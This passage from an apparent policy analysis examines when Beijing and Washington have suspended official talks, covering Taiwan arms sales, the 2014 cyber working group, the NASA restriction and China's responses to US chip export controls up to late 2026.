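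Trump's officials say that American forces need the weapons for the war with Iran, but Glaser and Munk write that many observers suspect him of accommodating Xi or using the sales as leverage. Taiwan's defence minister said in September that Washington had given no notice of any change to existing sales (Wu, 2026, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*).

In May, Chinese officials reportedly pressed Trump over the package by indicating that they could not approve Colby's visit until he had decided on it. This claim comes from the same Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, according to StratNews Global's *Taiwan Arms Package Becomes New U.S.-China Flashpoint*. The visit was still blocked in August, according to *傳國防部次長訪華計劃受阻* (2026), an article in the American edition of the Sing Tao newspaper (星島日報). By then Beijing was complaining about the previous year's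 sales, and the two sides also disagreed about the arrangements, so some of the delay may have had nothing to do with Taiwan.

In September, Chinese officials told Washington that they intended to cancel Xi's visit, a much more valuable meeting, if the US approved new arms for Taiwan beforehand, according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Beijing had not yet publicly confirmed the visit. But the threat was far more precise than the public warnings before Pelosi's trip, because the officials specified both what would trigger a response and which meeting Washington would lose.

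No new arms package came, and the summit went ahead. The threat may have worked, but Trump had other possible reasons to wait. If Beijing had cancelled the summit, it would also have removed the occasion on which the presidents agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel, without having to mention AI.

Taiwan was still a subject at the summit. Before it, Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard (2026) reported in *China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* that Xi might raise the 1982 communiqué during a visit to the US National Archives. Finley (2026), in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, cites the US ambassador, David Perdue, as saying that Trump described the sales to Xi as routine and asked whether China would like to buy American arms too. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions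 the meeting left unresolved.

### Taiwan after Shenzhen

As of early December 2026, Beijing does not appear to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it was suspending any official dialogue with Washington because of Taiwan. Colby's visit and the threat to the September summit are the closest cases. In Shenzhen in November, Xi praised cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants and said the two countries could deepen it. Beijing had suspended cooperation in both areas in 2022.

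Neither government seems to have announced a second round of nuclear arms control consultations, although officials may have discussed nuclear weapons in other settings. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen covered AI but not nuclear arms control, according to Xinhua. The $14 billion arms package had been on hold for months by then, so this is some evidence that arms sales were never the only obstacle. The evidence is not conclusive, because Washington had announced its largest package ever less than a year before and had not promised to stop selling arms.

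Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "avoid major disruptions to China-U.S. relations" over Taiwan. This was milder than his warning in May that the two countries could come into conflict. The published account did not mention arms sales or name any talks at risk, but the pending arms package is an obvious candidate for a major disruption. Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwan independence, according to Xinhua. In September, Xi had urged him to go further and say that Washington opposed it.

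Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Wu in September that neither government wanted a break while two more summits were due before the end of the year. The second is in Miami in mid-December. Ma still expected arms sales to resume eventually. Glaser and Munk warn that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends, because Chinese officials now believe they have a say in when the United States sells arms.

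One recommendation is for the White House to begin with a small part of the $14 billion package. The record since 2008 offers some support for this, since small sales have rarely led Beijing to halt a dialogue. But splitting the package into many parts would produce the kind of steady announcements that Lin complained about in July 2024.

If Trump waits until after Miami, Beijing would have no imminent summit to threaten. It would have to choose between smaller protests, such as refusing military visits, and suspending a dialogue, perhaps the one on AI.

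## Cyber security talks broken off in 2014, and suspensions by Washington

In May 2014 Beijing suspended talks with the United States on cyber security, a subject much closer to AI than climate or drugs are. The cause was a dispute over hacking itself, not Taiwan, as the US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Washington has also halted contact with Beijing, and one of its halts, which Congress wrote into law, has lasted far longer than any of Beijing's.

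### What the Cyber Working Group did

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant publicly traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army, as FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts. (FireEye later bought Mandiant.) On 13 April the two governments announced a working group on cyber security during Secretary of State John Kerry's visit to Beijing, according to a University of Southern California database of exchanges.

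The group first met in Washington on 8 July 2013. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry led it, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. The Americans wanted to discuss which international laws and norms apply online. The Chinese delegation arrived with a strong complaint of its own, because Edward Snowden, a former US government contractor, had told a Hong Kong newspaper that America's National Security Agency had run more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China.

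The published results were modest. The two sides would keep discussing norms, and their computer emergency teams, which respond to attacks, would cooperate, according to *US-China S&ED, CWG and SSD Key Outcomes* from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. The working group met for the second and last time in early December. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted afterwards that nobody had reported publicly on what it discussed.

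### The indictment and Beijing's answer

The Justice Department announced the indictment on 19 May 2014. FireEye describes it as the first time the US government had charged another government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. Prosecutors accused the officers of stealing secrets from nuclear power, metals and solar companies to help Chinese state-owned firms, according to DW's *China summons US ambassador*.

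Foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang replied the same day in *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014). He called the charges "deliberately fabricated" and devoted a long paragraph to American spying. He announced that China was suspending the working group's activities, citing a "lack of sincerity on the part of the US", and said it would "react further" as the situation developed. The ministry also summoned the US ambassador, Max Baucus.

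Qin made one verifiable demand, that Washington withdraw the indictment. Beijing's demands in 2022 and 2024 were much vaguer. A specific demand is riskier for the government making it, because everyone can see when the other side refuses. Washington did refuse, and the charges against the five officers still stand.

It is hard to say how much the two countries lost, because the working group had met only twice and achieved little. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued at the time that the governments had lost a chance to raise concerns in private. They disagreed, for example, about what kinds of spying were acceptable. Washington distinguished between spying for political or military purposes, which it regarded as normal, and stealing trade secrets to benefit companies. In a speech in June 2014, when the working group no longer existed, Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong rejected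 that distinction as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Obama administration expected a short break. A senior White House adviser was optimistic that China would return to the group, but Kerry left Beijing in July without an agreement to restart it, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014).

### How a new channel replaced the old one

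Washington increased the pressure instead of withdrawing the charges. It charged another Chinese citizen with stealing aerospace secrets in August 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers. By September, news outlets were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. A week before Xi's state visit, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

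Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's senior official for law enforcement, to Washington before the visit. He and American officials finished four days of meetings on 12 September, according to Reuters' *U.S., Chinese officials meet on cyber security issues* (2015).

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments also set up a dialogue on cybercrime, due to meet twice a year. It would check how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional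 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

The new dialogue met in Washington on 1 December 2015, eighteen months after the suspension. The US attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and China's top police official chaired it, according to the official summary, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They were much more senior than Painter and Dai, and their departments could investigate hacking cases. The governments moved the discussion of norms to a separate group of experts, which first met in 2016, according to the International Business Times.

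Beijing therefore came back without getting the indictment withdrawn. It may have considered avoiding sanctions a better reason to talk, and Obama never imposed the ones his officials had been preparing. The new name and ministries also helped, because no Chinese official had to announce that the old group was resuming. Beijing gained more by suspending drug cooperation in 2022, a suspension it ended only after Washington took a Chinese police institute off a trade blacklist.

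The cybercrime dialogue had a hotline too. The presidents agreed to it in September 2015, and the two sides held a joint tabletop exercise the following April, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident. In June 2016 they were still deciding how to put the hotline into operation, according to an official summary held by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. By that standard, an AI incident channel that has not opened after ten weeks is not especially late. The Trump administration replaced the cyber channel in 2017 with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cyber security, which seems to have met once and then lapsed.

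### Whether hacking fell after the 2015 agreement

Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply, but it started to fall before the agreement. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it counted 262 successful intrusions by these groups, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. It recorded more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

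FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' agreement and just after the indictment, when the two governments had no working group on the subject. It attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends, the publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. It found a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thinks Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

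FireEye could count only the intrusions that its own products and investigators detected, so it could not tell hackers who had stopped from those who had become better at hiding. Even so, it saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the agreement. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms involved in making semiconductors, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

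The improvement probably did not last either. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, publicly accused China of breaking the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war.

The evidence therefore does not show that the talks reduced hacking. The threat of punishment is at least as likely to have done so, and American officials who want to combine AI talks with pressure can cite 2014 and 2015 in support. But the pressure also ended the working group permanently, and it targeted hacking, which Beijing could order its own people to reduce. No government can prevent AI accidents simply by ordering its companies not to have them.

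### A dispute inside the subject of the talks

Beijing suspended the cyber security talks in 2014 over a US action on cyber security, so this was hardly a case of linking talks to an unrelated dispute. Keeping Taiwan out of the talks would not have prevented the suspension.

Chip export controls could do the same to the AI dialogue. In 2026 the Treasury runs the dialogue while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, much as the State Department ran the working group in 2014 while the Justice Department prepared the indictment. To Beijing, one government was then asking for cooperation and punishing China over the same subject, which is roughly what Qin meant by a lack of sincerity.

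Most of the differences between the two cases suggest that the AI talks are less likely to be suspended. The indictment charged five serving officers by name, while a chip rule restricts companies. Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue after years of chip controls, whereas the indictment was new. The cyber working group also handled no other business that would have given Beijing a reason to keep it going, while the AI dialogue may be part of trade talks that Beijing values.

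A closer equivalent to the 2014 indictment would be criminal charges against Chinese officials, or engineers working for them, over the theft of an American AI model. Prosecutors would bring such a case when they had the evidence, perhaps without consulting the Treasury about its next meeting with He Lifeng. Beijing would then have to decide, as it did in 2014, whether to suspend talks because of a dispute over the subject being discussed.

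### The balloon and Blinken's visit

The best-known suspension by Washington lasted a few months. On 3 February 2023, hours before Antony Blinken was due to leave for Beijing, the State Department postponed his trip because a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. A senior official told reporters that Washington had noted China's "statement of regret", but said the balloon was "a clear violation of our sovereignty as well as international law" (Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy* (2023)). China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course.

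Washington also gave a practical reason for postponing Blinken's two-day visit to Beijing. An official said the balloon would have "significantly narrowed the agenda", according to Semafor.

The administration was careful not to cut contact altogether. It said it would keep lines of communication open, according to VOA, and Blinken told Beijing that he would travel "when conditions allow" (Lee, 2023, *America's top diplomat is cancelling his high-stakes trip to China*). He met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks later. Beijing, however, refused a call between defence chiefs during the same episode.

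HuffPost's *Antony Blinken Explains Why He Canceled Trip To China* reports that Blinken's condition for a new date was that China show "it wants to engage in a responsible manner". This was no easier to test than Beijing's demands for respect. He arrived in Beijing on 18 June, four and a half months late, though Beijing caused some of the delay. Trump went less far in October 2025, when he threatened to call off a meeting with Xi but then held it.

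### The law against NASA's dealings with China

Congress can stop contact for much longer. In April 2011 it barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote the provision, objected to cooperation because of China's human rights abuses, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*.

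The Obama administration tested the law almost at once. In May 2011 OSTP's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister and other officials during two official dialogues in Washington. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found in *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) that OSTP had broken the law. According to Physics Today, Holdren told a House hearing that he had acted on the Justice Department's advice, and his office then faced a large budget cut.

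The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* argues that the law is unconstitutional where it interferes with the president's power to conduct diplomacy. The argument may be right, but an official who relies on it takes a risk because Congress controls OSTP's budget.

The restriction applies only to money in the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to keep renewing it. It did so most recently in *Public Law 119–74*, signed in January 2026. The restriction would end if legislators left it out, but someone would have to propose that and explain why NASA should work with China. Officials and experts were still debating repeal almost fifteen years later, according to Payload. In February 2026 two senior Republicans, John Moolenaar and Charles Grassley, asked whether NASA was enforcing the law strictly enough, according to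 Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

The law has exceptions. Northwestern tells its researchers that work that also includes a third country is generally allowed. NASA and OSTP can also hold a bilateral meeting if they consult the FBI and certify that it carries no risk of passing on technology, data or other information important to national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights violations. They must send Congress the certificate at least 30 days before the meeting, with the agenda, main participants, place and time.

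For the AI talks, the part about OSTP matters more than the part about NASA. OSTP advises the president on AI, and its director, Michael Kratsios, commented publicly on the new dialogue in September. But it would struggle to certify that a discussion of how to test advanced models carried no risk of passing on useful information, and it could not help on the incident channel if it needed 30 days' notice to answer a call. The Treasury does not face this restriction, which is an advantage of having Bessent lead the talks, intended or not.

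The same law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every quarter on its employees' official travel to China, including the purpose of each trip. The requirement does not stop Commerce's AI specialists from attending a meeting in Beijing, but they would know that legislators would read about it.

### The science agreement that expired

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It set terms for joint research by government scientists on subjects from influenza to crop pests, and the governments usually renewed it every five years.

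By 2023 many in Washington thought the terms too generous to a country that had become a scientific rival. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that US officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents from joint projects which China had commercialised without any American benefit. The Biden administration extended the agreement for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024 while it negotiated. It then let the agreement expire on 27 August 2024. (McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, dates the lapse to 2023, when the last full five-year term ended.)

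Neither side called this a suspension, and they kept negotiating. They signed a five-year renewal on 13 December 2024, and China's science ministry said it took effect from 27 August, which left no gap on paper (Xinhua, *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years*, 2024).

The new agreement is much narrower, covering only basic research between the two governments. It has new rules on sharing data and on the safety of visiting scientists, including protection from arbitrary detention. Washington sought all of the main changes, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. McKenzie reports that the agreement also excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI in US policy. If the AI dialogue stopped, government scientists could not use the science agreement to continue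 the technical work.

The agreement is not a treaty, so Biden's officials could let it expire and revive it without a vote in the Senate. They signed the renewal five weeks before Trump took office. The changes to the agreement had apparently not softened Republican opposition, according to Han and Razdan. Legislators had proposed bills requiring the State Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before renewing any such agreement with China, but none had passed. That requirement would have left the administration much less time to complete the renewal.

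### How the two governments compare

The table measures each halt to the next formal meeting, or to its closest equivalent.

| What stopped | Who stopped it | Reason given | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and OSTP contacts, April 2011 | Congress, by law | Human rights | More than 15 years, with exceptions |
| Cyber Working Group, May 2014 | Beijing, through a spokesman | Indictment of five officers | 18 months, until a replacement met |
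| Eight kinds of talks and cooperation, August 2022 | Beijing, in a written notice | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 3 to 25 months, where the date is known |
| Blinken's visit, February 2023 | State Department | Balloon over the United States | 4½ months |
| Nuclear arms control talks, July 2024 | Beijing, through a spokesman | Arms sales to Taiwan | More than 28 months; no second round reported |
| Science agreement, August 2024 | Nobody announced a halt; the term ran out | Washington wanted new terms | 3½ months |

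When Beijing halts talks, its foreign ministry blames a particular American act and calls it an offence against China, even when Beijing has other reasons for stopping. American halts vary more. The State Department complained that the balloon had violated American sovereignty, much as Beijing does in its own complaints, but the science agreement expired because American officials disliked its terms, and the NASA restriction was never a response to a single incident.

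The US executive branch has usually been quicker than Beijing to restore contact. It wanted Blinken's visit to go ahead and the science agreement to continue, so both halts were short. Two cases are weak evidence, and Washington might be slower to resume a dialogue it did not value. The Trump administration did not pursue the AI talks for well over a year, though it never announced a halt.

Congress had some influence even on the two short halts. The State Department consulted legislators before it postponed Blinken's trip, and the administration negotiated the science agreement knowing that Republicans opposed it. But the executive could still reverse both halts on its own. Xi can similarly end a Chinese suspension at a summit, as he did at Bali and Woodside. No American president can offer at a summit to repeal the NASA restriction, because that takes a new law. Legislators who vote for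 repeal gain little and can expect opponents to call them soft on China.

A restriction in law is at least predictable. Chinese officials know that OSTP is hard to meet, and neither government can threaten to impose the restriction during an argument about something else. Congress is also slow, so it is unlikely to stop a particular AI meeting at a few days' notice, as either president could. But if legislators came to see the AI dialogue as a way for China to learn American secrets, they could restrict the Treasury in the same way by adding a sentence to a spending bill, and the dialogue might then stay closed long after both presidents wanted to resume it.

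## What Beijing did after each tightening of chip export controls

Beijing does not appear to have suspended any official talks because of a US chip rule, and it kept meeting American officials after each of the main rules issued since October 2022. It responded to those rules with mineral export bans, investigations of American companies, a complaint to the World Trade Organization and, in October 2025, rare earth controls so broad that Trump threatened to call off a summit.

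### Seven US steps and what followed

The last row covers less than three weeks, because the rule is so recent.

| US step | What it did | Beijing's answer | Official talks in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and Americans' help in making advanced chips | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | Biden and Xi met in Bali; climate talks resumed |
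| 17 October 2023 | Added the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Licences for graphite exports, announced three days later | Nuclear arms control talks; Woodside summit; defence policy talks resumed |
| 2 December 2024 | Restricted fast memory for AI chips, more tools and about 140 more companies | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US; antitrust investigation of Nvidia | Science agreement renewed; no AI talks |
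| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for AI chips worldwide | Protest; promise to look into complaints about older American chips | Bessent and He spoke by video; no AI talks |
| 13 May 2025 | Dropped the Diffusion Rule but warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's AI chips | Threat of legal action against companies that complied; slow approval of rare earth exports | Trade talks in London and Stockholm; no AI talks |
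| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates rule: extended the trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Wider rare earth controls; investigation of Qualcomm | Trade talks in Kuala Lumpur; Trump and Xi met in Busan |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries | Threat of countermeasures; none announced by early December | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen; no separate AI session reported |

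US-China contact sometimes increased after a new rule. Nine days after the October 2023 rule, Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited Washington to prepare for the Woodside summit. At the summit, four weeks after the rule, Xi agreed to restore military talks and open talks on AI.

Beijing also went ahead with the Geneva AI talks in May 2024 after a smaller tightening. A week before they opened, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, Biden announced he would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation protested about US restrictions.

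The entries for 2025 are less clear-cut. The Diffusion Rule was a worldwide system that also covered some AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). It never took effect in practice because the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, the administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining the tariff truce that the two governments had published a day earlier.

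The dispute escalated in late May, when Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China and American manufacturers complained that Beijing was approving rare earth exports too slowly. Bessent and He met in London in June, and by early July Washington had lifted the software restrictions in return for faster approvals. This showed Beijing that it could use minerals to get a technology restriction removed. Later in July, Washington also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April.

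Beijing did not suspend talks after any of the seven major chip rules, which suggests that it treats a big chip rule differently from a big arms sale to Taiwan. It suspended talks after two of the five largest arms sales, and at that rate seven rules would pass without a suspension only about 3% of the time. The evidence is much weaker if the comparison includes smaller sales. Beijing openly cut off a dialogue after about one in twelve of all the dates on which Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan, and at that rate seven rules would pass without a suspension more than half the time. The largest sales are the fairer comparison because the seven rules were also major. Both calculations treat each case as independent, which is a questionable assumption.

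Beijing had less to suspend in some of these cases. By October 2022 it had already cut most military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The AI talks did not yet exist in October 2023, and they had lapsed by the time of the 2025 rules. The November 2026 rule is the only test of how Beijing treats an AI dialogue that both governments say they want.

### The affiliates rule and the rare earth controls of 2025

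American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Listed Chinese companies could get around this by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On 29 September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This affiliates rule affected thousands of subsidiaries at once. It was not specifically about chips, but Huawei and several of China's main chipmakers were on the list.

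Relations had been improving until then. Bessent and He had reached an outline deal on TikTok in Madrid two weeks earlier, and Trump and Xi were planning to meet in South Korea at the end of October.

On 9 October, China's commerce ministry announced controls on five more rare earths, in addition to the seven it already controlled. From December, companies in other countries would also have needed a Chinese licence to export some products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The ministry was copying Washington's chip controls, which cover foreign goods that contain or depend on US technology. It planned to review licence applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

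*China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) called these China's strictest rare earth controls yet and said they gave Beijing more leverage before the leaders' meeting. Officials probably had the measures ready before the affiliates rule came out, and the rule gave them a reason to act. They could hardly have drafted the controls in the few working days between the two.

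On 10 October President Trump wrote that there seemed to be "no reason" to meet Xi, and threatened an extra 100% tariff and new controls on software. China's commerce ministry blamed the new American restrictions for damaging the atmosphere, but Beijing did not withdraw from anything. On 14 October the ministry announced that officials from the two sides had held working-level talks the day before. The talks took place within the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which hosted the AI dialogue a year later.

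Bessent and He agreed on the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and the presidents approved it in Busan on 30 October. Washington cut tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended its October rare earth controls for the same period, and also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. It kept a separate ban on selling goods with military uses to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

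In six weeks, Beijing had got a major American restriction suspended without breaking off any talks. It needed those talks because a threat to withhold minerals is only useful if Beijing can negotiate what it would get in return for dropping it. When it halted nuclear arms control talks in 2024, it gained nothing comparable, and American arms sales to Taiwan continued.

Washington issued the affiliates rule despite the threat to rare earth supplies, which Beijing had already restricted that spring. At almost the same time, in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a late September 2025 discussion among China specialists, one contributor wrote that fear of losing Chinese supplies was making the Trump administration less willing to greatly expand chip controls. That fear seems to have had more effect after Busan. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) describes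 an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals.

Both sides kept to the bargain only loosely. In May 2026, Washington acted against Chinese companies' overseas units, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Beijing agreed to the new AI dialogue the same month. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly.

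### What the rule of November 2026 does

Chinese companies were coming to rely on chips they could legally rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7%.

The legal text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with this in two main ways:

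- Anyone supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, whoever the customer is, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

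"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. One Nvidia H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among several buildings.

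The rule leaves some gaps on purpose. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. According to Stan, Chinese companies can also still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, where Washington can watch them more easily. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

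The Commerce Department normally writes chip rules, but this time it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. Bessent, who leads the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, whereas in the 2014 cyber dispute the diplomats were separate from the prosecutors. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup" and the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

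Officials had begun work on the rule well before the summit. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August that a small group was preparing it, so Washington was drafting new limits on Chinese AI companies when Bessent discussed AI with He in New York. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) explains that releasing the rule became more urgent after news reports that the Commerce Department had let chips reach Chinese companies. It also notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi.

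### What Beijing has done since

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry's spokesman called the rule "economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, Global Times reported. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, which in practice means the trade truce, and neither mentioned the AI dialogue.

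The rule took effect two days later, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of supplying chips to Chinese customers, on the Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian companies. By going its own way, Washington seemed to have met the condition in the Chinese commerce ministry's threat.

Beijing nevertheless made a concession the next day. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, and it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Instead, the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The previous suspension had lasted a year, so the two-month extension continued to allow exports but gave Beijing an early chance to reconsider. Soon afterwards, a China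 Southern Airlines subsidiary announced that it would buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

Beijing's reasons are open to interpretation. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, as saying that China was showing "some patience" while Washington worked out what it wanted. He said Beijing's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip restriction went further.

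Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, saw the extension as a message to Trump. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned that month and then returned after Trump lobbied for him. Wilder thought Beijing had probably already planned the extension but might have announced it early to show its approval. The Straits Times found no evidence connecting the announcement to Huang's return.

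On 30 November three US agencies warned American businesses about recent Chinese laws, and the next day China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "malicious suppression" through export controls and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The ministry announced no countermeasures. As of early December, China had apparently responded to the November rule only with angry statements.

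Beijing still retaliated against some US restrictions in 2026. On 5 August, after the US telecommunications regulator imposed restrictions, it tightened export controls on drones, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and placed six American organisations on a countermeasures list. The commerce ministry called the package "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). The first AI dialogue took place six weeks later.

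### Why Beijing uses minerals instead of ending talks

Restricting mineral exports hurts the United States far more than suspending AI talks would. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, and American manufacturers of weapons, cars and chips cannot quickly replace these supplies. In a simplified comparison of costs and benefits, suspending the talks would put very little pressure on Washington, which would lose a forum that the Trump administration ignored for more than a year.

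Each time Beijing uses the minerals threat, other countries have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, which makes the threat less effective. Beijing therefore has reason to save it for disputes it cares about a great deal, which may be why it has not used it over the November rule so far.

Beijing also wants the truce to last. Xi is preparing for a party congress in 2027, where he is widely expected to win a fourth term, and is still removing senior officials. A new trade war would distract him. The Straits Times suggests he is relying on his good relationship with Trump to get through the dispute. Breaking off talks that the two presidents announced together would probably hurt that relationship.

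American chips may matter less to Beijing than they used to. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because China had become less anxious for relief as it built up its own industry. But Trump first said that the subject had not come up, and then said that it had.

Nvidia's H200 chip offers some support for this. By May, Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s to each of about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Chinese suppliers already had more than 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

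This explanation works less well for the November rule. Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad in large numbers, so they still wanted them. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington enforced the new rule well, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American computing capacity in 2027 would be twelve times what is available to Chinese companies, instead of six times. A loss on that scale would matter to Beijing, which wants to catch up in AI. Its calm response suggests that it doubts Washington will take all three steps, or hopes to talk Washington out of them.

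Beijing has some reason to hope for looser controls, because Washington has often eased them around high-level meetings. A contributor to a ChinaFile discussion argued that Chinese officials had spent months using the prospect of a summit to seek concessions on Taiwan and export controls, including permission to buy the H20. Washington approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, a few weeks after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Trump and Nvidia also had commercial reasons to want those sales, so Beijing's diplomacy was probably only part of the explanation. Still, if Beijing expects to win exemptions through talks, it has a good reason to continue them.

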